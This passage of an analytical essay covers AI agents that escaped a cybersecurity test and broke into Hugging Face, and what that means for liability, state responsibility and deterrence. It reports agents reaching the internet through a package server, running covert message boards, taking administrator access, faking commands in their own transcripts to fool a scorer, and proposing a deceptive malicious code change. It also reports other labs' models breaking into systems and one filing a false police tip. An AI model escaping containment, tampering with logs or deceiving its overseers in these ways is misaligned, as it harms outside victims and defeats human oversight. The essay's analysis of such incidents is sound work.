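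All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff or the police. But better fakes would have been harder to find. The two reports are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues say the agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

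Agents may also have altered the message board. On 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents gained administrator access to the system it ran on. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

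OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions for the investigation, and could remove confidential details from the published findings. It did not pay the researchers, but it gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models. They disclosed that they wanted to keep good relations with AI companies and avoid discouraging them from inviting outsiders in. But they contradicted OpenAI on motive, which suggests the arrangement left them reasonably independent. They could not check records that OpenAI did not supply, and checking OpenAI's own report was outside their remit.

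None of this casts much doubt on who was responsible, because a company is very unlikely to falsify records to show that its own agents broke into another company. The records are less reliable on questions where falsifying them could help OpenAI avoid blame, such as how much its staff knew beforehand.

### Warnings since May

In September, Erard (2026) reported in *El hackeo a Hugging Face por los agentes rebeldes de OpenAI empezó* that an investigation had found the agents preparing the attack months in advance. OpenAI's report confirms that similar behaviour began in May, but the events it describes were less connected than the plan that "preparing" implies.

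On 8 May, an agent that could not open some files it needed tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. On 13 May, an agent tried to get a file from Hugging Face with an access code left exposed online. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package server, and others had used exposed codes to create a page on Hugging Face.

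OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the Hugging Face activity of 26 May to the July break-in. It also replaced the package server in early July, which erased the old message board. The July agents had to build a new one, and the agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different board hours earlier.

The strongest connection between May and July is training. OpenAI was training the research model while agents could use the package server to reach the internet and talk to each other. Some agents did well on their tasks by cheating in these ways, and training then made the model more likely to cheat like this again. The July agents had therefore probably inherited a tendency to cheat, though perhaps not a plan.

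OpenAI missed several chances to stop the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, investigators discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

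In June, then, OpenAI knew which test was responsible within its own network, but its response did not match the danger. The company concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### If the victim had been a government

The security specialist Bruce Schneier thought that if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, the result "would be an international crisis". Nobody can test that prediction, and what follows is also conjecture, but the evidence available to Hugging Face shows how a government might have made a mistake.

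An investigator who had only the victim's logs could have mistaken the attack for the work of a professional spy agency. The intruder used other people's machines as relays, scrambled its traffic and sent its commands through ordinary public websites. About 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July, after an agent happened to find a way into Hugging Face's servers early that morning and hundreds of others joined in. That timing could also have misled the investigator, because a human attacker might well choose a weekend, when fewer staff would be at work.

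The attack subsided early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. A government in a dispute with its neighbour might have interpreted this as an orderly withdrawal.

If the logs had then pointed to a company in a rival country, that company's claim that a test had gone wrong would have sounded like an excuse, much as a government's claim that terrorists had stolen its bomb would. The company could have offered transcripts as proof, but the transcripts would have come from the party under suspicion. Hugging Face was much more willing to believe OpenAI. On the day of the admission, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies already did business together, and both gained from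 settling the matter quickly. A hostile government would probably have demanded much more evidence, and might have retaliated before getting it.

### Other companies' agents

Anthropic's agents also acted on outside systems in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real but did not try to hide what they did.

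Meta confirmed a similar break-in at another company, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In all these cases, the public attribution rests on the developer's statement that the model was its own.

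A smaller incident took much longer to come to light. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The message was marked as spam, and the police learned where it came from only when Anthropic traced it and told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the dispute that followed, in which the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Unlike Hugging Face, which knew it had an intruder to find, the police had no reason to start an investigation, so the source would probably have remained unknown if Anthropic had not searched its own records.

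## Who answers for an attack that no person ordered?

Even after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors had no obvious defendant, because no person had decided to break in. Threatening to punish people who order attacks can't prevent an attack that nobody ordered, but making companies pay for the damage their agents do can still give them a reason to take care. Foreign victims have fewer options, because international law rarely holds a government responsible for what a private company in its country does.

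### Three thefts that look alike

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a health ministry's database and copies two million patient records. The ministry can trace the intruder only to a server in a neighbouring country. The neighbour's intelligence service may have told the agent to steal the records. A company there may have asked its agent for statistics on drug prices, and the agent may have broken in because the published figures were incomplete. Or a criminal may have run an open-weight model on a private machine and told it to find something worth selling.

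| | Intelligence service | Company's stray agent | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intended the theft? | The service | Nobody | The criminal |
| Who is answerable? | The state | Probably the company | The criminal |
| Where is the best evidence? | Intercepted orders, informants | The company's logs | The criminal's mistakes, payments and computer |
| What might have prevented it? | Fear of retaliation | Fear of having to pay for accidents | Fear of arrest |

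Better security at the ministry might have stopped all three.

A human burglar usually causes the harm, intends it and is answerable for it. In the company's case, the agent caused the theft and nobody intended it, but a court might still make the company pay.

Nobody at the company weighed the gain from a theft against the likely penalty, so a tenfold increase in the penalty for deliberate theft would have changed nothing. But a penalty that also covers accidents can influence the earlier decision to give the agent internet access and little supervision.

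### How liability encourages care

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that training and deploying advanced AI creates risks for people who have no agreement with the developer. Making developers pay for the resulting harm leads them to take those risks into account.

Suppose a precaution costs k and cuts the chance of a damaging accident from p₀ to p₁. Let D be the damages, and let a be the chance that the victim identifies the company and makes it pay. The precaution saves the company money when

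$$k < a \times D \times (p_0 - p_1)$$

For example, a $1 million precaution that cuts the likelihood of a $50 million accident from 10% to 2% prevents $4 million of expected damage. A company that expects to pay for half of its accidents saves $2 million and takes the precaution. If it expects to pay for only a fifth of them, it saves $800,000 and skips the precaution. Attribution therefore still matters, although investigators only have to identify the company, not prove anyone's intent.

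Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law should judge them, and the people and companies that use them, by objective standards. These include negligence, under which a company pays for harm if it took less than reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was.

A court may not need to understand the model to find fault. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), compares this to a case in which a self-driving car runs a red light and a court can infer fault from the circumstances.

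Voss (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that Weil prefers strict liability. The law already applies it to blasting and keeping wild animals, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Weil would also make developers buy insurance before using a new model internally, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not running on a finished product. Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*.

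Strict liability also removes one reason for a company to avoid studying how its agents misbehave. Under a negligence rule, that research creates evidence that the company knew of the danger, so it may prefer not to look. A strictly liable company pays whether or not it knew, so the research can only help it avoid accidents. It may still want to hide an accident that nobody has traced to it.

Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* warns that broad liability for software developers could bring a dynamic industry to "a dramatic halt". This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every harmful use of a model, but a much weaker one to making them liable only for break-ins by their own agents, which they chose to run and could have contained.

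Some lawyers would instead treat an agent like an employee, whose employer usually pays for wrongs done on the job. But *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a wrong, and software currently has no legal duties to breach. The institute sees this as a reason to give agents duties of their own. Strict liability seems simpler, because a court would not have to decide whether a program can do wrong.

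### The missing criminal

The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors would struggle because the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires them to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI knew at the time that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

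Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intentions to the company that ran it. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that someone might be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act even for an attack that no person ordered. One part of the Act covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage", and running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off might qualify. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did damage without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

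The comparison is weak on one point because the recklessness provision still requires intentional access, as Voss notes. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company could honestly say it did not know this might happen. He thinks that after several such incidents, the next one is at least "knowing". Such a record helps to show recklessness, but a company that knows its agents sometimes escape still does not know that they are entering a particular computer.

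In August 2026, an appeals court considered who "accesses" a computer through an agent, in a case where Amazon was trying to block Perplexity's shopping agent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that the court held that a person, not the agent, accesses the computer. Yang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the court thought this person was probably the user, partly because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). This reasoning would not help OpenAI much, because it ran the agents on its own systems and no customer was directing them.

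Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

A victim may also choose not to sue. Voss, citing Weil, notes that Hugging Face had an unusually good opportunity to sue OpenAI, because OpenAI had identified itself, described how it weakened its safeguards and could afford to pay. But Hugging Face apparently did not want to. If companies expect their victims to be this forgiving, the value of *a* in the formula is low even when attribution is perfect.

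On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on behalf of the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted the attack. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

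According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then refused to give full details.

Some of the strongest evidence on whether the attack was foreseeable comes from a May 2026 paper that Voss cites and OpenAI helped to write. It describes ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking in July. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, obtained 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it often used a different flaw from the assigned one. When the researchers switched on OpenAI's normal safety filters, they blocked every attempt to exploit a flaw. OpenAI reduced such safeguards for the July test.

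OpenAI could reply that testers have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. Voss repeats the common comparison to crash tests, in which engineers may disable a car's brakes without committing a crime. The comparison justifies testing without safeguards, but engineers still have to keep the car off public roads.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it is a poor defence against the claim that the harm was foreseeable, because if every major lab knew about the problem,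 OpenAI presumably did too.

OpenAI can't escape liability simply by arguing that the agents acted autonomously. A California law in force since January 2026, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, rules out this defence in lawsuits over harm done by AI. A defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else shares the blame.

Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. He also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000. If each action against Hugging Face counts, 17,000 of them would cost $42.5 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court-ordered changes may matter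 more than either sum. They would work as denial by making another escape less likely.

### When is a state responsible?

California can sue OpenAI because the company does business there. The health ministry in the invented case has to deal with a foreign country, so it also needs to know whether the theft counts as that country's own act.

A set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is the usual starting point. Courts and governments treat much of their content as existing law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for its organs, such as its army, police and ministries. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Under Article 8, a state is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

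The International Court of Justice set a strict test of control in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The court held the United States responsible for its own actions, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred.

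In 1999 a UN war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. A government can therefore supply or shelter attackers without becoming legally responsible for the attack itself. Roll Call's *The law of cyber self defense is far from clear* (2015) called this "a major legal hurdle" for victims of hackers with unclear ties to a government.

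In the invented cases, the state is responsible for its intelligence service's theft. It is responsible for the criminal's theft only if officials instructed the criminal or controlled the operation. It is not responsible for the company's stray agent, even if the company has government contracts. The company had lost control of the agent, so it would be odd to conclude that the government had effective control.

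In a similar case, OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. On the ordinary reading of the articles, the break-in was not an act of the United States. Australia could still ask the American government to investigate, or pursue OpenAI under domestic law.

The distinction also limits retaliation. A victim may take countermeasures only against a state that has itself broken international law. Countermeasures are steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling the attacker's servers. If the victim blames the wrong state, its countermeasures may be illegal. The victim can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats.

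### The duty to prevent harm

A state that is not responsible for an attack may still be responsible for failing to stop it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled against Albania after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed sailors. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It ruled that Albania should have warned the ships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

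The court's method for establishing what Albania knew is also useful for cyberattacks. The court refused to assume that Albania knew what was in its waters just because it controlled them. But because Britain could not gather evidence inside Albania, the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

Governments disagree about whether this duty, often called due diligence, binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does. Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow such use of their territory.

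Even if the duty is binding, it fits stray agents badly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to international law in cyberspace, supports a duty to stop serious harm once a state knows about it, but not a general duty to prevent future attacks. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until it was over, so the American government could hardly have been obliged to stop it.

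The duty is more useful against the criminal in the invented case, who may keep attacking for months. If the health ministry sends its neighbour the server's address and the neighbour does nothing, the neighbour can no longer plausibly say it didn't know.

Repeated accidents could strengthen a claim against a government that ignores them. After 80 losses of control at one company, officials know about the general danger, even if they don't know about the next attack. It is unsettled whether that general knowledge is enough to hold the government responsible. A stricter duty would have some of the drawbacks of threatening states over poorly guarded nuclear material, including giving them a reason to keep quiet about accidents.

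### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

Investigators would find stray agents sooner if the agents carried identification. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring, logs of what agents do, and identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues described channels for reporting incidents and ways to link an agent to a legally accountable person or company.

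| Measure | What an investigator could establish | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identifier | Which company or service vouches for the agent | Who gave it the task |
| Link to a verified person or company | Who is answerable for the agent | Whether a thief was using the account |
| Activity log | What the agent did and what its instructions were | Anything the agent did outside the logged system |
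| Incident report | That an attack took place and whose agent was responsible | Incidents the company missed or hid |

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, is one way to identify AI agents. Software signs each request an agent sends with the operator's secret key, and websites can verify the signature. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on standards for AI agents that includes identity.

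Signatures are most useful for agents behaving as intended. An agent that breaks out of a test and relays its traffic through a stranger's computer may no longer use the signing software. Websites can't block all unsigned traffic, because ordinary people's browsers don't sign requests either.

Logs would help more in such a case if they are stored where the agents can't alter them. OpenAI's agents faked some of the commands in their own transcripts, so a useful log also needs an independent source, such as the cloud company whose machines the agents ran on. Full logs would contain a lot of private information about ordinary users, which is a good reason to limit who can read them and how long companies keep them.

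The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and organisations using these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The July agents were taking an internal test, so these provisions would not have covered them. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

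Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days of discovery. The state's definition covers a loss of control only when it causes death or injury, so a data theft would not qualify as one. It might still qualify under the category that covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe.

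A deadline that starts at discovery also does little about companies that aren't looking. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review its own records, and two of them had not noticed anything. A requirement to search test records regularly would have uncovered those cases sooner.

These measures would do little against the criminal in the invented case. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can omit the identifier, delete the logs and report nothing. An intelligence service could do the same, or use a company's stolen signing key to create a false flag. Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues suggested that companies renting out computing power could help monitor agents that no model provider oversees, but this would miss anyone who runs an agent on their own hardware.

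If most legitimate agents carried identification, an unidentified agent would look more suspicious, but that would not mean a criminal or a spy had sent it, since the July agents had a law-abiding operator.

### "The agent did it"

If governments treat accidents leniently, a state may order an attack and call it an accident. It could tell an agent to learn about a rival's air defences, set no limits, and express surprise when the agent breaks into the defence ministry. Or it could have a friendly company run the agent, and the company's story would sound much like OpenAI's true one.

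The law gives a state less protection than this suggests. If its own intelligence service ran the agent, the service's actions are the state's, and Article 7 makes it hard to escape responsibility by arguing that the operation exceeded its orders. A state can plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to obey the law, but Article 23 rules out that plea if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. No court has applied these articles to an AI agent, though it is hard to see why a state should escape responsibility for software it chose to run. A company's claim that an attack was an accident deserves similar treatment. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro argues that "The AI acted on its own" may be true but does not settle who is responsible.

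A government can more easily use the excuse that no person ordered an attack when a private company runs the agent, because the victim then has to prove that the government gave instructions or had effective control. The company's logs could help, but even an innocent government might refuse to hand them over, since they could reveal secret abilities or information about unrelated customers.

A victim can avoid part of the problem by demanding compensation even for accidents. Suppose a state gains 10 from a break-in and would face a penalty of 40 if the victim knew it was deliberate. If the victim accepts the state's claim that it was an accident and asks for nothing, the state keeps its 10. If the victim demands 12 in compensation and reliably gets it, the state loses 2 even when the victim believes the excuse. An honest state also pays 12 after a real accident, which gives it a reason to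 prevent accidents. But compensation normally reflects the victim's loss, and stolen military plans may be worth far more to the thief than any damage the victim can prove.

The choice of targets can also help test whether an attack was an accident. Suppose the victim initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and that a stray agent would reach military secrets 5% of the time and a spy's agent 50% of the time. After one break-in that reaches military secrets, the chance that it was an accident falls to about 9%. After two independent ones, it falls to about 1%. But accidents may not be independent. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face in both May and July because it hosted material related to their tests, so an investigator who treated the second visit as proof of a plan would have been wrong.

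## Does better attribution always strengthen deterrence?

Better attribution strengthens deterrence when it makes the victim more likely to punish the real attacker. But some improvements make the victim more hesitant to punish, and attackers who expect this become more willing to attack. Baliga and colleagues show how this can happen in a mathematical model with several possible attackers. The single-attacker formula, in which a threat deters when B is less than C(q − q₀), treats the chances of punishment, q and q₀, as fixed. In their model, those chances depend on whom the victim suspects, and one state's behaviour changes how guilty the others look.

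### Players, moves and payoffs

There are n possible attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one attacker, selected at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it; otherwise, nobody gets one. The defender then receives a signal representing all its evidence about whether there was an attack and who was behind it. One possible signal is that everything looks normal. The defender decides whether to retaliate and against whom, and it may punish more than one suspect.

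The signals are imperfect. An attack by attacker i produces signal s with probability πᵢˢ, and the same signal appears with probability π₀ˢ when nobody has attacked.

| Event | Effect on attacker i | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|---|
| i attacks | Gains xᵢ | Loses K |
| The defender punishes i, who is guilty | Loses 1 | Gains yᵢ |
| The defender punishes i, who is innocent | Loses 1 | Gains yᵢ but loses 1 |

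The defender's gain from retaliating could come from interrupting the attack, building a reputation or satisfying angry voters. This gain is always less than 1, so the defender never benefits from knowingly punishing an innocent state. It is also less than K, so the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and retaliate. Each attacker knows its own x and the defender knows its own y, while everyone else knows only how likely the different values are.

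Both sides then follow a cutoff rule. The defender punishes i after signal s if yᵢ is greater than 1 − βᵢˢ, where βᵢˢ is the probability that i is guilty. A defender that would gain 0.3 from retaliating therefore has to be more than 70% sure. The attacker goes ahead if

$$x_i > \sum_s (\pi_i^s - \pi_0^s)\, r_i^s$$

where rᵢˢ is the chance that the defender punishes i after signal s. The right-hand side is the extra risk of punishment that comes from attacking, which is q − q₀ again.

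### How one attacker gives cover to another

The probability that attacker i is guilty after signal s is

$$\beta_i^s = \frac{\gamma p_i \pi_i^s}{n\pi_0^s + \gamma \sum_j p_j(\pi_j^s - \pi_0^s)}$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that i attacks when it has the opportunity. The numerator covers the cases in which i gets an opportunity, attacks and produces the signal. The denominator covers every way the signal can arise. Its first term, nπ₀ˢ, reflects how often the signal would appear if nobody attacked, and the sum adds the extra appearances that each attacker j causes. Each attacker gets an opportunity with probability γ/n, and multiplying the numerator and denominator by n gives the form above.

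Suppose there are two potential attackers, A and B, and γ is 0.5. Each attacks with probability 0.2 when it has the chance. An ambiguous signal appears with probability 0.8 after an attack by either one, and with probability 0.05 when nobody attacks. The numerator for each is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the denominator is 2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.25. Given this signal, each is therefore guilty with probability 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.36.

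Now A becomes more aggressive, and its attack probability rises to 0.6, which raises the bottom of the fraction to 0.4. A's probability of guilt rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.4 = 0.60, and B's falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.20, even though B's behavior hasn't changed.

Suppose the defender's benefit from correct retaliation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9. Before A's change, the defender punishes B only if that benefit exceeds 0.68, which happens 24% of the time. After the change, the threshold is 0.80, which the benefit exceeds 11% of the time. An attack raises the probability of the signal by 0.75, so B's expected penalty is 0.75 times the chance of retaliation.

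| | A attacks with probability 0.2 | A attacks with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is guilty | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Probability that B is guilty | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| A's expected penalty for attacking | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| B's expected penalty for attacking | 0.18 | 0.08 |

B will now attack for any gain above 0.08, down from 0.18. This is only B's first response, not the equilibrium, in which nobody wants to change course given what the others are doing. If B's attack probability rises to 0.3, B becomes more suspect again and its expected penalty climbs to about 0.15. A's expected penalty falls from 0.42 to 0.37, so B's attacks now also reduce suspicion of A.

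Baliga and colleagues prove that the process always settles at a single equilibrium. In some theories of crime waves, a town can get stuck with either high or low crime, because more crime overstretches the police. Suspicion works differently because it depends on how the attackers compare with each other. If A and B both double their attack probability to 0.4, the suspicion on each rises to 0.40, because a smaller share of the signals are false alarms.

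A government can't safely deter its rivals one at a time. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. Wolitzky told MIT News that always retaliating against those two would let North Korea and Iran act with impunity, and that "focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake". The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that states behave this way is anecdotal. Russia has used North Korean and Iranian tools to disguise its attacks, which fits the theory, but nobody knows whether it would have attacked less without that cover.

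### Improvements that backfire

Some improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. Fewer false alarms help because each remaining alarm is more convincing. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can identify the culprits, or if better detection doesn't change how well it can identify them.

However, a new clue can weaken deterrence by making older clues less convincing. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States relies on one clue to detect a North Korean attack, traffic from North Korean servers. This traffic appears after 75% of attacks, and 25% of the time when there is no attack. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea's gain from attacking is a third as large as its loss from being punished. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25% of the time.

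American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. They can find it in a quarter of all attacks, and it proves North Korea was responsible. But when they see the servers without the code, they now have a reason to suspect a false alarm. If North Korea kept attacking 25% of the time, the probability of an attack given the servers alone would fall from 50% to 40%, and the United States would stop retaliating on that evidence. Certain punishment after a quarter of attacks is too little to deter North Korea, so it attacks more. In the new equilibrium, it attacks a third of the time. One benefit is that the chance of the United States punishing an innocent North Korea falls from 17% to 8%.

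Better detection can also weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In another hypothetical case, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. One kind of evidence points mainly to Israel, and another initially appears only after Saudi attacks. Iran then learns to detect the third of Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these produce the second kind of evidence, which therefore no longer proves that Saudi Arabia was responsible.

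| Stage | Israel attacks | Saudi Arabia attacks | Certainty that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | Certainty that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 80% | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Better detection, same behaviour | 80% | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment | 80% | 100% | 62% | 56% |
| Israel no longer fears it either | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% |

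Each attack figure is the chance that a state attacks when it has the opportunity. Iran detects more attacks than before but punishes nobody. Deterrence of Israel also weakens because Saudi Arabia's extra attacks make evidence that points to Israel less reliable.

Baliga and colleagues conclude, oddly, that a defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting one it can't attribute confidently enough to punish. That holds for deterrence, but a hospital or power company still needs to detect intruders on its network so it can remove them and repair the damage. The better lesson is to invest in identification along with detection.

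These results depend on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement in attribution can only help the defender, because it makes retaliation more accurate without changing how often others attack. In practice, attackers learn something about the defender's abilities from its public accusations, so the harmful effects would probably be weaker than in the examples but still present.

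### Who is worth imitating?

To study false flags, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker in their model disguise its attacks as another state's. Other things being equal, this attacker prefers to imitate states that attack often, because they are already the natural suspects. It also prefers to imitate states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, though the reason for this is less obvious.

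Suppose states X and Y each launch 20 attacks. Investigators find X's signature after 18 of X's attacks, but Y's after only 10 of Y's. A third state launches five attacks. If it disguises them as X's, they make up 5 of the 23 attacks with X's signature, or 22%. If it disguises them as Y's, they make up 5 of 15, or 33%. The third state is better hidden when it imitates X because X's signature is more often genuine.

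Reliable signatures therefore attract forgers, provided the forgers can copy them, which is much easier with code than with plutonium.

A reputation for aggression can also protect a state. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation that had infiltrated government and business networks around the world from computers in China. They named the Chinese state as a possible culprit but said another state might be operating from China to mislead them. China could use that possibility to deny responsibility.

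### Promising in advance when to retaliate

Successful deterrence makes a defender less willing to retaliate. If A and B in the worked example each cut their attack probability to 0.05, the ambiguous signal is usually a false alarm. Each is then 15% likely to be guilty, and the defender punishes each 5% of the time, so both have reason to attack more often.

A defender can avoid this problem by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, for example through standing military orders. Baliga and colleagues show that the best commitment makes every attacker attack less, or at least no more, but it does not call for more retaliation after every signal. Their example has one attacker, a strong signal three times as likely after an attack as without one, and a weak signal equally likely either way.

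| | Without commitment | With the best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack takes place | 50% | 25% |
| Retaliation after the weak signal | 50% | 0% |
| Retaliation after the strong signal | 50% | 75% |

Retaliating after the weak signal cannot deter anyone, because attacking does not make that signal more likely. The uncommitted defender still retaliates after it, because attacks are so common that half of the weak signals follow a real attack. Once the firmer response to strong evidence has reduced attacks, only a quarter of the weak signals follow a real attack, so retaliating after one would mostly punish an innocent state.

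A server's location is weak evidence of who launched a cyberattack, which is an argument against proposals to hold governments responsible for every attack from their territory. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, describes how such a policy might go wrong. In its scenario, Iranian spies steal plans for a fighter jet through a server in China, using North Korean techniques. The United States blames China and paralyses its military networks for a week. China responds by attacking Washington's electricity grid, and the exchange ends with an American missile strike. The essay recommends firm retaliation when the evidence is clear and restraint when it isn't. It also advises governments to concentrate on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, because their attacks are easy to attribute and they have a lot to lose, even if others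 are more aggressive.

Adding milder weapons can weaken deterrence too. If a defender that could respond only with a severe cyberattack gains a milder option, it might choose that option whenever it has doubts, and attackers would expect this. In the model, a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence. But Baliga and colleagues acknowledge leaving out some objections to threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack, including the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

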